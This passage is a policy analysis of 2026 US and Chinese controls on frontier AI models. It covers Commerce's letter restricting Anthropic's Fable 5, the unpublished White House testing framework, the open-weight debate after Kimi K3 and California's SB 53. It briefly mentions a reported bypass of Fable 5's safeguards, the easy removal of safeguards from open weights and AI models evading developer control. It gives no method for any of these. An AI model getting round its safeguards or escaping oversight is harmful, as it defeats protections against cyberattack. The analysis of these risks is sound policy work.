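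Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. A customer who queries Fable 5 receives an answer but no copy of the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no source code or technology. BIS still had those opinions on its website when the letter went out. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. This objection is probably the hardest for Commerce to answer, since it relies on the department's own advice. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were worried for the same reason.

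The military-intelligence rule raises a different problem, because it names particular countries but the letter applied to every foreigner. A Canadian accountant needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence officer. Commerce could argue that a narrower rule would fail because the officer might pose as the accountant, but Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

Four House members, two from each party, questioned the procedure in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public. In their reading, the 2018 Act requires both steps before Commerce controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability and remained unrestricted.

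Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to cancel the directive. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, it argued among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal on 30 June gave Legion most of what it wanted in practice, and the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion's best reply might be that Lutnick had reserved the right to reconsider the controls. If the case ends because there is nothing left to decide, the questions about remote access will remain unresolved until Commerce sends another such letter.

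### Compared with the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States had tried to control the export of AI models once before, in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended export controls to the weights of advanced closed models, so a company would have needed permission to send them to many countries. Mayer Brown notes that the rule did not control the models themselves. The 2026 letter went further by covering people who would never receive the weights.

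The earlier rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model. The second exemption worked as a test of marginal risk. As far as anyone has disclosed, the letter to Anthropic contained no comparison with open-weight models. US export rules generally exclude information that is already public, so Commerce would find it harder to use this kind of letter against an open-weight model after its release.

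The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which Commerce said "would have stifled American innovation", and chose not to enforce it in the meantime. The rule had been public, so companies could work out whether it applied to them, but Lutnick acted a year later by private letter to one company. As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS publish a temporary control describing the technical features that concern it, so that all developers would know whether it applied to them.

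### How good was the evidence?

The government has not published a technical case for the letter. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic, journalists and one congressional hearing.

Someone had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic later said the report came from researchers at Amazon. Amazon is a partner in Project Glasswing and sells access to Anthropic's models. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. According to Axios, the administration said Anthropic had failed to take the warning seriously.

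Anthropic disputed how much the report proved. It said the demonstration it reviewed had produced only minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without anyone having to defeat a safeguard. It also said every developer's safeguards have some gaps, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of advanced models. Anthropic tried to make gaps narrow or hard to find and watched for people using them, and had kept customers' data for 30 days to do this monitoring.

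This was an argument about marginal risk. If GPT-5.5 gave attackers the same help, removing Fable 5 would not protect anyone. The argument is sound for the results Anthropic described, but it does not rule out that an attacker could have obtained more harmful results by the same method. The government may have feared that a limited way past the safeguards would lead to a broader one, and Anthropic itself thought that someone would probably find a general way past them eventually. But Anthropic also said that outside testers and the US and British governments had helped test the safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total, and that nobody had yet found a general way past them. Officials published no test result that contradicted this.

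Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest public defence of the letter at a House budget hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about Jassy, and he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When she pressed him on whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the department, and described the government's usual practice of making independent assessments of frontier models. In the reported exchange, he gave no test results and did not say whether CAISI had examined this particular weakness before Lutnick signed the letter.

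Kessler also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said that "is informed" letters do not need their approval. That may be a good answer on the military-intelligence rule, but it does not address the House members' question about emerging technologies, which concerned a different legal ground with its own procedure. Even if the law did not require a review, one would have let the Defense Department comment on a decision about hacking. The department includes the NSA, and the order of 2 June had just made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models were dangerous enough to warrant attention.

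Just Security noted speculation that the government had another motive and was singling out Anthropic. The company and the Defense Department had been fighting since February over the department's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government's secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dismiss, but there is no direct evidence for it, and OpenAI also had to limit a release two weeks later.

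The public evidence would not have met NTIA's 2024 standard of significant evidence of risk, though the classified evidence might have. The best argument for acting first is that a government that believes criminals are about to gain a powerful tool cannot spend months consulting. That argument would justify a temporary shutdown better than it justifies how little the government explained once the models were available again.

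### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. On 4 August they explained it to company staff at a private meeting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the framework's being unclassified did not oblige anyone to publish it.

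Accounts of the meeting differ. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies present had agreed to the arrangement. A week later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that none of them had publicly described a final agreement and that the government had not announced when testing would begin. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way.

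Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it would not apply to open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The framework would focus on the best models from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This is partly sensible, because those models were the best at hacking and Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for a secret NSA test. But it means that the government would look hardest at models whose developers can still monitor users and withdraw access. An American company that planned to publish the weights of an equally capable model would apparently face no review. Officials had to revisit the question of open weights after the release of Kimi K3.

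It makes sense to keep the tests secret, because a detailed hacking benchmark could help attackers improve their own models, and developers could train a model to do badly on it. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on who becomes a trusted partner, how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge the result. Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay confidential, but argues that secrecy puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage because only the largest companies know the rules.

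The framework was still unpublished the next day, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models it covers. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, then urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

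### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump published a second voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the Accord is not limited to future, more powerful AI.

The Accord concerns how companies check themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) describes four layers of oversight, with both internal and external audits.

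None of these commitments limits who may receive a model. An auditor might find that a company had ignored its own tests of hacking ability, and the embarrassment could lead the company to delay a release, but the reported terms do not require a delay. Open Magazine reported that the government was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. Even then, the Accord would regulate only how companies manage their risks, unless the government also added a rule about release.

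### Does release depend on approval?

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step while it helped develop a process for later releases. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

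The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. The government sets the standard, decides who gets a model early and tells the company when it may release the model publicly. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but it accepts that restricting Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main worry is that, with no public criteria, a president could abuse the system by holding back one company's model while approving a rival's, or by giving one political party early access before an election.

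The administration can reply that the order forbids mandatory licensing and that OpenAI agreed to a request. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview before any official publicly asked it to, and a developer whose model caused a serious attack would itself suffer. But when Kessler was asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next company come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

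The order sets no penalty for a US developer that ignores the framework and releases a model with strong hacking capabilities to the public. But Commerce could send the developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and unless the developer could quickly separate its American users from its foreign ones, it would have to shut the model down for everyone. It could sue, and might win, but it would lose customers to rivals in the meantime, so most companies would rather give the government 30 days.

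Leading US developers of closed models therefore do not need a licence, but they would take a large risk by releasing a model over the government's objection. How often the government objects is unknown. Several companies have released stronger models since the summer, but because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell which of them waited for permission. A formal licensing law would probably restrict more models than this arrangement. It would also normally give companies reasons for a refusal, a deadline and a right of appeal. In its response to the letter, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

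## The US decision on restricting open weights after Kimi K3

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the government create a supportive environment for open-weight models and help startups and academics get computing power. It left developers to choose between open and closed release. A year later, Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 prompted some officials to revive plans to limit Chinese open-weight models. Within about a week, the administration had restated its support for open weights and was accusing Moonshot of copying American models, a complaint that has little to do with cyberattacks.

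The Action Plan also asked CAISI to test leading models for cyber and weapons risks, and to look for backdoors and other weaknesses in rival countries' AI systems that Americans were using. These two tasks match a distinction CISA had drawn during NTIA's review between harms that a model's user wants and harms that the user is trying to avoid. Most of the measures officials discussed after Kimi K3 would have protected companies from the models they run but done little to stop criminals.

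### Four plans to limit Chinese models

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day, K3 ranked first on a well-known coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that K3 had revived interest in restrictions that officials had considered and dropped, mostly in 2025.

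| Measure | How it would have worked | Effect on a criminal who already has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | The Commerce Department adds Chinese AI developers to its list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply | None |
| Security advisory | The NSA and the White House's cyber office warn companies about threats from Chinese developers | None |
| Conditions on hosting | US companies may host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for a breach | Small, unless the criminal relies on a US host |
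| Supply-chain rules | Commerce uses its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-weight models | Probably small, since the rules would bind lawful businesses |

Axios' sources said that officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation had stopped all of these plans. Some of those officials had since left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and fear of cyberattacks had grown. One source expected the government to put gradual pressure on US companies through procurement rules and the threat of Entity List designations, rather than impose a formal ban. Another described a campaign to publicise possible backdoors in Chinese models and encourage American developers to publish better models.

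An Entity List designation would be a poor way to restrict open weights, because the list controls what Americans send to a foreign company, and people who download K3 are receiving something from one. Axios' source thought a designation would effectively cut off American access without a licence. That might happen in practice, because large companies tend to avoid dealing with listed firms, but a small company that already had the weights could probably keep using them.

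As reported, the plans depended on the developer's nationality, and none set a level of hacking ability at which a model would become too dangerous. A weak Chinese model would have faced the same conditions as a strong one, and an American model with K3's abilities would have faced none.

### From hacking to copying

Later that week, several senior officials made similar public statements about Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused the company of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Kratsios said ordinary distillation was vital to open innovation but covert copying on an industrial scale was unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". The US trade representative and a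 senior State Department official also alleged theft.

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* pointed out that this position would let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting the open-weight models that American businesses use.

On 23 July, British and American testers reported that K3 was significantly worse at cyberattack than the leading closed models, which would have made a ban harder to justify that week. Officials would also have had to explain why a rule based on cyber risk spared American open-weight models of similar ability. An accusation of theft avoids that problem because it applies only to whoever did the copying. Officials did not say that either consideration had changed their minds.

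Not everyone accepted the accusation. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who did not think K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation". The researcher Nathan Lambert also thought that people overstated distillation's effect. These are informed opinions, but none of the three had access to Moonshot's records, and Kratsios may have had intelligence that he could not publish.

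Even if Kratsios was right, whether a model was copied is a poor test of its cyber risk. Distilling a closed model would be just as serious a theft if the developer never published the weights. The administration's complaint also would not apply to a developer that honestly trained a model to be excellent at writing exploits and released it to everyone. Action against copying would reduce cyber risk only indirectly, by slowing down developers that depend on American models, and if Ball and Lambert are right, it would not slow them much.

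### The autumn of 2026

After July, the discussion moved towards what a Chinese developer needs before it can publish a model. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), rejected both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It recommended gathering evidence about them while taking "direct action to degrade China's AI developers", which it accused of smuggling American-designed chips, renting computing power abroad to avoid export controls, and distilling American models.

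In September, Khawam (2026) accepted in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and argued that export controls could still work, but "only at the right chokepoints".

In November the Commerce Department acted on one such chokepoint, remote access to computing power. Its new rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. CNAS dates the rule to 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in such data centres without importing them. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

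This rule could delay a dangerous open-weight model more than any of the plans in the table, because a developer cannot publish a model it has not trained. But it would slow Moonshot's closed models just as much, whether they translate documents or write exploits. It also would not affect K3 or GLM-5.3, which are already public.

The dispute over sanctions on individual companies also continued. On 21 October, China's commerce ministry said it "firmly opposes" US sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Two weeks later, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) still treated a ban on open-weight models as hypothetical in *Where the Weight Lies*, asking what one would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

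### Who took which side

The main public defence of open weights was *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July. Nvidia organised it, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). More than 200 organisations signed, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI and Google joined a few days late, after reporters noticed their absence, and Anthropic did not sign.

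Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, cloud companies rent out the computers that models run on, and startups save money by building on free weights. These interests do not make their arguments wrong, and the security companies among them have some expertise in defence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He worried most that authoritarian governments would build models more powerful than America's, a danger he thought did not depend on whether they published the weights. Masnick, a critic of the company, was unconvinced and wrote in his headline that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good".

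Others supported regulating open models without banning them. Tech Policy Press' *US Governments AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, like everyone else. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes several tiers of release, with wider access for models that their developers have shown to be safe.

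The practical disagreement was therefore less about banning all open weights than about whether a developer should have to pass a test before publishing a very capable model. For a model that fails, and that nobody can make safe, the test would work as a ban. The argument for such a rule on cyber grounds has four premises:

1. Open-weight models will become good enough at hacking to be dangerous.
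2. Attackers can remove their safeguards.
3. Defenders cannot fix their systems in time.
4. A restriction would delay attackers.

All four have to hold. Even if a model were dangerous and its safeguards could be removed, a restriction would not be justified if it failed to keep the model from attackers for a useful length of time.

### Will open models become dangerous?

Uren thought so, and predicted in July that open-weight models would soon be capable of attacks like the one by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. The British estimate that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones supported his prediction, as did the exploit-writing scores of GLM-5.3, which came out three weeks after he wrote.

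The industry letter's signatories did not really deny this, but answered that skill at hacking is not dangerous in itself, because defenders can use it too. They wrote that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect and simulate attacks.

They are right that defenders need such models, but defenders do not necessarily need them to be open. The companies in Mosk's study benefited from a head start, which open release removes because a bank's security team and the criminals targeting the bank get the same model on the same day. The bank still has the advantage of knowing its own systems better. But a large bank could have used a closed model, and a small charity without security staff may not use either kind.

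The premise is therefore reasonably well supported for exploit-writing. It is weaker as a claim about total damage, because the government tests did not measure how much a model adds to what human attackers can do. Attackers also do a lot of harm without exploits. Uren's newsletter describes a hacker who entered Romania's land registry agency with valid login details, wiped its database and backups, and halted the country's property market. It also reports the US Justice Department's estimate that the Scattered Spider group, known for tricking IT help desks into giving it access, took part in more than 100 break-ins that led to over $100 million in ransom payments. A rule about exploit-writing models would not have prevented such crimes.

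### Can attackers remove the safeguards?

This is the least disputed premise. The industry signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace. Uren cites research from May 2026 in which removing the safeguards was quick and easy. Open-weight models often have few safeguards to begin with. According to CNAS, a DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with crimes such as hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, whereas similar American models refused almost every request.

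The best objection is that safeguards on closed models also stop defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, using closed models to read the attackers' logs meant sending real attack commands and exploit code to the models' developers. Their filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept its sensitive data on its own machines. It used the model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, find the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of days.

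A supporter of restriction can reply that developers could solve this by giving verified defenders special access, and Anthropic opened such a programme in October. It would help a company that had applied in advance, but perhaps not one that discovers an attack outside working hours and has never heard of the programme. It would also not help an organisation that cannot share its logs with anyone.

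Still, Hugging Face needed a model to read logs, not to write new browser exploits. GLM-5.2 was good enough for that, though far behind the best closed models at exploitation. The case is a strong reason to keep models like GLM-5.2 available. It is weaker evidence that defenders need the weights of a model several times better at attack, and the loss of safeguards matters more as models improve.

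### Can defenders fix their systems in time?

To fix a flaw, someone has to find it, the vendor has to write a patch, and every user has to install the patch. AI has made finding flaws much faster. Uren's newsletter reported that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days of July, probably because researchers were finding them with AI, although nobody had confirmed this. A company that runs Linux then has to work out which of the 442 affect it, test the fixes and restart its servers. Meanwhile, attackers can study the same fixes, as Epoch AI did in its Firefox experiment.

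The industry letter is more hopeful. It argues that open models let many teams examine software and find and repair flaws that a few companies would miss. This argument has some merit, because a flaw repaired everywhere is gone for good. A long enough effort might therefore leave attackers with much less to find, and the 442 Linux flaws would then be a sign of progress. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly supports a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

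But this reply is about the long run, while the premise is about the months after a release. Open models help people find flaws and write patches. They help less with putting fixes in place, which for a hospital may mean taking a scanner out of service or replacing equipment whose maker no longer issues patches. Defenders get early access before release, so a temporary restriction is easier to justify here than a permanent one. A temporary restriction would give vendors time to fix the flaws a new model can find, and a deadline for doing so.

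There is not yet good evidence on how long developers should hold back a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's for two weeks. If a product's typical user takes three months to install an update, a two-week delay protects only the users who update fastest.

### Would a restriction delay attackers?

How long a restriction delays attackers depends on when the first equally capable model it does not cover comes out. Suppose the United States forbids an American company to publish a model in January, and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one in March. The restriction has delayed attackers by two months. If the Chinese model had already come out in December, the restriction would not delay attackers at all and would harm only the American company and its users.

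The second case was closer to the truth in the summer of 2026. The British institute's two candidates for the strongest open-weight model at hacking were both Chinese, and K3 and GLM-5.3 then surpassed them. A rule that applied only to American developers would have kept very little from criminals. Just Security published a similar argument that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would make more of the world build on Chinese models. Most governments, universities and startups cannot afford to train a leading model, so they will adapt whichever open one is best.

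An earlier essay in Just Security also objected that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, which would end open access in any ordinary sense. It added that the controls would do little about misuse by people inside the country. R Street's *Model Panic* raises the broader question of whether limiting access to one provider controls the capability or only decides "who can use it easily".

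Advocates of restriction reply that making something harder to use does a good deal to deter amateurs, who give up sooner than professionals. They also argue that a country does not need to control every developer if only a handful in the world can train such a model. At the end of 2026 those developers were mostly in the United States and China, so an agreement between the two governments could cover nearly all of them. In September the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, but they have no such agreement on open weights. Without one, this premise is the weakest of the four.

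### Would it favour a few large companies?

Even an effective restriction would have drawbacks. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that those companies or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, and OpenAI signed the industry letter.

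OpenAI's Ball makes an economic case against open weights. According to Truth on the Market, which rejects his claims, he argues that open weights discourage investment in more advanced models and will lead to the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Neither claim is about cyberattacks or gives a reason to think open models are dangerous.

The signatories also argued that competition improves security. If a few closed models do most of the world's work, they said, a single breach or hidden fault could affect everyone, and outsiders could not inspect the models for faults. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which began with models inside OpenAI, partly supports this argument. Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate, and compares them to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

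These costs are real, but their size depends on how broad the rule is. A restriction on all Chinese models, or all open ones, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheap competitors. A restriction on only the one or two open models a year that pass a high threshold for hacking ability would leave startups with plenty of other models, including last year's. The burden of testing is a bigger problem for small developers, unless the government pays for it.

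### What a restriction could reach

The United States would find it hard to restrict weights that are already public. American export rules generally exclude published information, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights left most open development outside the controls. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) write that the United States has no legal tools to regulate published weights, and that Chinese policy exploits this. Congress could pass a new law, but it would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

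With such a law, the government could reach some people much more easily than others.

| Who the rule would bind | What it could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| American developers | Stop a release before anyone has a copy | Foreign developers |
| Hosting platforms, such as Hugging Face | Remove the official download and most reposted copies | Foreign websites, file-sharing networks and private copies |
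| Cloud providers | Refuse to run a named model for customers | Foreign clouds, private hardware, hijacked accounts and disguised copies |
| Business users | End most commercial use through procurement rules or liability | Criminals, and anyone outside the country |
| Chip suppliers and data centres | Slow the training of a foreign developer's next model | Every model already published |

Controls on cloud providers are more useful for larger models, because weights take up memory in proportion to the number of parameters. Compressed to four bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters occupy about 1.4 terabytes, so almost anyone who wants to run it has to rent a group of data-centre machines. A rule for cloud providers might therefore have kept K3 from many amateurs in July. GLM-5.3, a better hacking model that came out six weeks later, has 320 billion parameters. At the same compression they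 occupy about 160 gigabytes, so the model can run on a single expensive workstation without a cloud provider.

Cloud providers would also have to know what their customers were running. They can easily block a model they offer themselves, but to detect a renamed and slightly modified copy on a rented machine, they would have to inspect customers' files, and customers such as banks and hospitals pay for those files to stay private.

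Rules for business users would be the easiest to enforce but the least useful for preventing cyberattacks. A manufacturer that uses K3 to answer customers' emails will stop if its lawyers tell it to, but it wouldn't have used the model for attacks anyway. Such rules make sense if the concern is a backdoor in the model or dependence on Chinese suppliers. They would also have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 during its investigation.

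That leaves the period before publication, when the developer still has the only copy. Only a government with authority over the developer can impose restrictions then, and for the strongest open-weight models of 2026, that was the Chinese government.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government had also begun to worry about these models. In early July, before K3 came out, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, compared the possible limits with the US controls on Mythos 5 and linked them to concern about hacking. But on 17 July, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference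 in Shanghai to "encourage open-source".

Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says that publishing weights earns Chinese developers goodwill and attention from investors, and brings business to Chinese cloud services. It adds that companies short of chips have another reason to publish, because they struggle to serve many customers themselves. Cheung and Wang predicted in August that Beijing would adopt a tiered system in which developers release basic models freely, submit advanced ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

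On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published draft additions to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official notice, covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

The draft names cyber harm more directly than any of the American plans for Chinese models. MOFCOM's spokesperson said in a published interview, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), that the draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI. The spokesperson said that attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it could endanger national and common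 security if non-state groups obtained it. The ministry gave no test results or recorded attacks as evidence.

Large models fall under the restricted category if they meet any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank in the world's top ten

None of these criteria measures hacking ability. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would have to qualify through its training or its ranking. The draft also sets separate conditions on training data and would prohibit exporting models trained on what China classifies as core national data.

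The controls are lenient on open weights. They do not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. A company needs a licence to publish restricted AI technology, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically, so the company can in effect export as soon as it reports. Foreigners can keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps without an export licence. A company does need a licence to put a restricted model on servers abroad, but this too is automatic in lower-risk cases, such as the company's own overseas cloud.

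An open model can therefore be exempt from controls that apply to a closed one. 荣 compares K3 with Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but only ERNIE's weights are restricted, because K3's are public. The American AI Diffusion Rule made the same exemption. This is backwards as protection against cyberattack, since criminals can get K3 but not ERNIE. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop a foreign company from buying technology that China has kept private, or if the government accepts that it cannot recall what is already public.

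The ministry's explanation does not specify how the prohibition on malicious-code technology applies to a general model such as GLM-5.3, which can write exploits but also translate poetry and fix spreadsheets. If officials treated a successor as prohibited technology because it can write exploits, cyber harm alone would be enough to stop its developer from publishing the weights. If they treated it as an ordinary large model, the developer would get a licence automatically.

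Early enforcement appeared lenient. Developers had to register exports of the listed technologies from 16 October, while the ministries prepared the final rules. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article by an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) noted that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration mainly gave Beijing more oversight of technology going abroad. In its summary of *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS nevertheless saw a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights.

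For the United States, the draft supports both sides of the argument about delay. As written, it would let Chinese developers keep publishing, so an American restriction on open weights would still achieve little by itself. But Chinese officials could later stop granting the licences that the draft makes automatic. China could then hold back the next GLM before anyone had a copy, which Washington cannot do.

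## How later state laws and federal bills define cyber harm

While officials in Washington argued about Chinese models, California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to plan for severe risks and disclose what they find, but none of these laws lets officials stop a model's release. Several bills in Congress would let the federal government do so. The laws and bills use similar language about cyberattacks, but they differ on whether they cover attacks that a person carries out with only help from a model.

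### The gap in SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". Unlike SB 1047, it has no duty of care and no ban on releasing a dangerous model.

ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

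- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Assistance counts only for the weapons in the first item, and cyberattacks appear only in the second. The definition therefore covers a model that gives a terrorist expert help with nerve gas, but not one that gives a person equally expert help with a cyberattack, however much damage the attack does.

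SB 53 mentions intervention and supervision as well as "oversight", and requires only that they be human. Where the legislature had particular people in mind, as in the item on evading control, it named them. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, could still argue that a criminal directing a model does not exercise "oversight", because the word suggests someone trying to keep the model safe.

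It would be easier to argue that the criminal's involvement was not "meaningful". If a gang types one instruction and returns the next day to find the attack finished, the model arguably acted without supervision, even though people started it. Such an attack is no longer far-fetched, since Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten tries. In most recorded cases, though, people did more. Anthropic estimated that in the spying campaign it disclosed in late 2025, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at a few decision points. A court could well find those decisions meaningful, and then even a mostly automated attack would fall outside SB 53's definition.

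Because of this gap, a company can comply with SB 53 without addressing help for human hackers in its framework, although it may choose to do so. The law also doesn't require it to report an attack in which its model only gave advice. Wiener's office named "AI-enabled hacking" as a growing risk when presenting the bill, but the definition omits much of it. Legislators may have wanted to avoid treating ordinary security work as dangerous.

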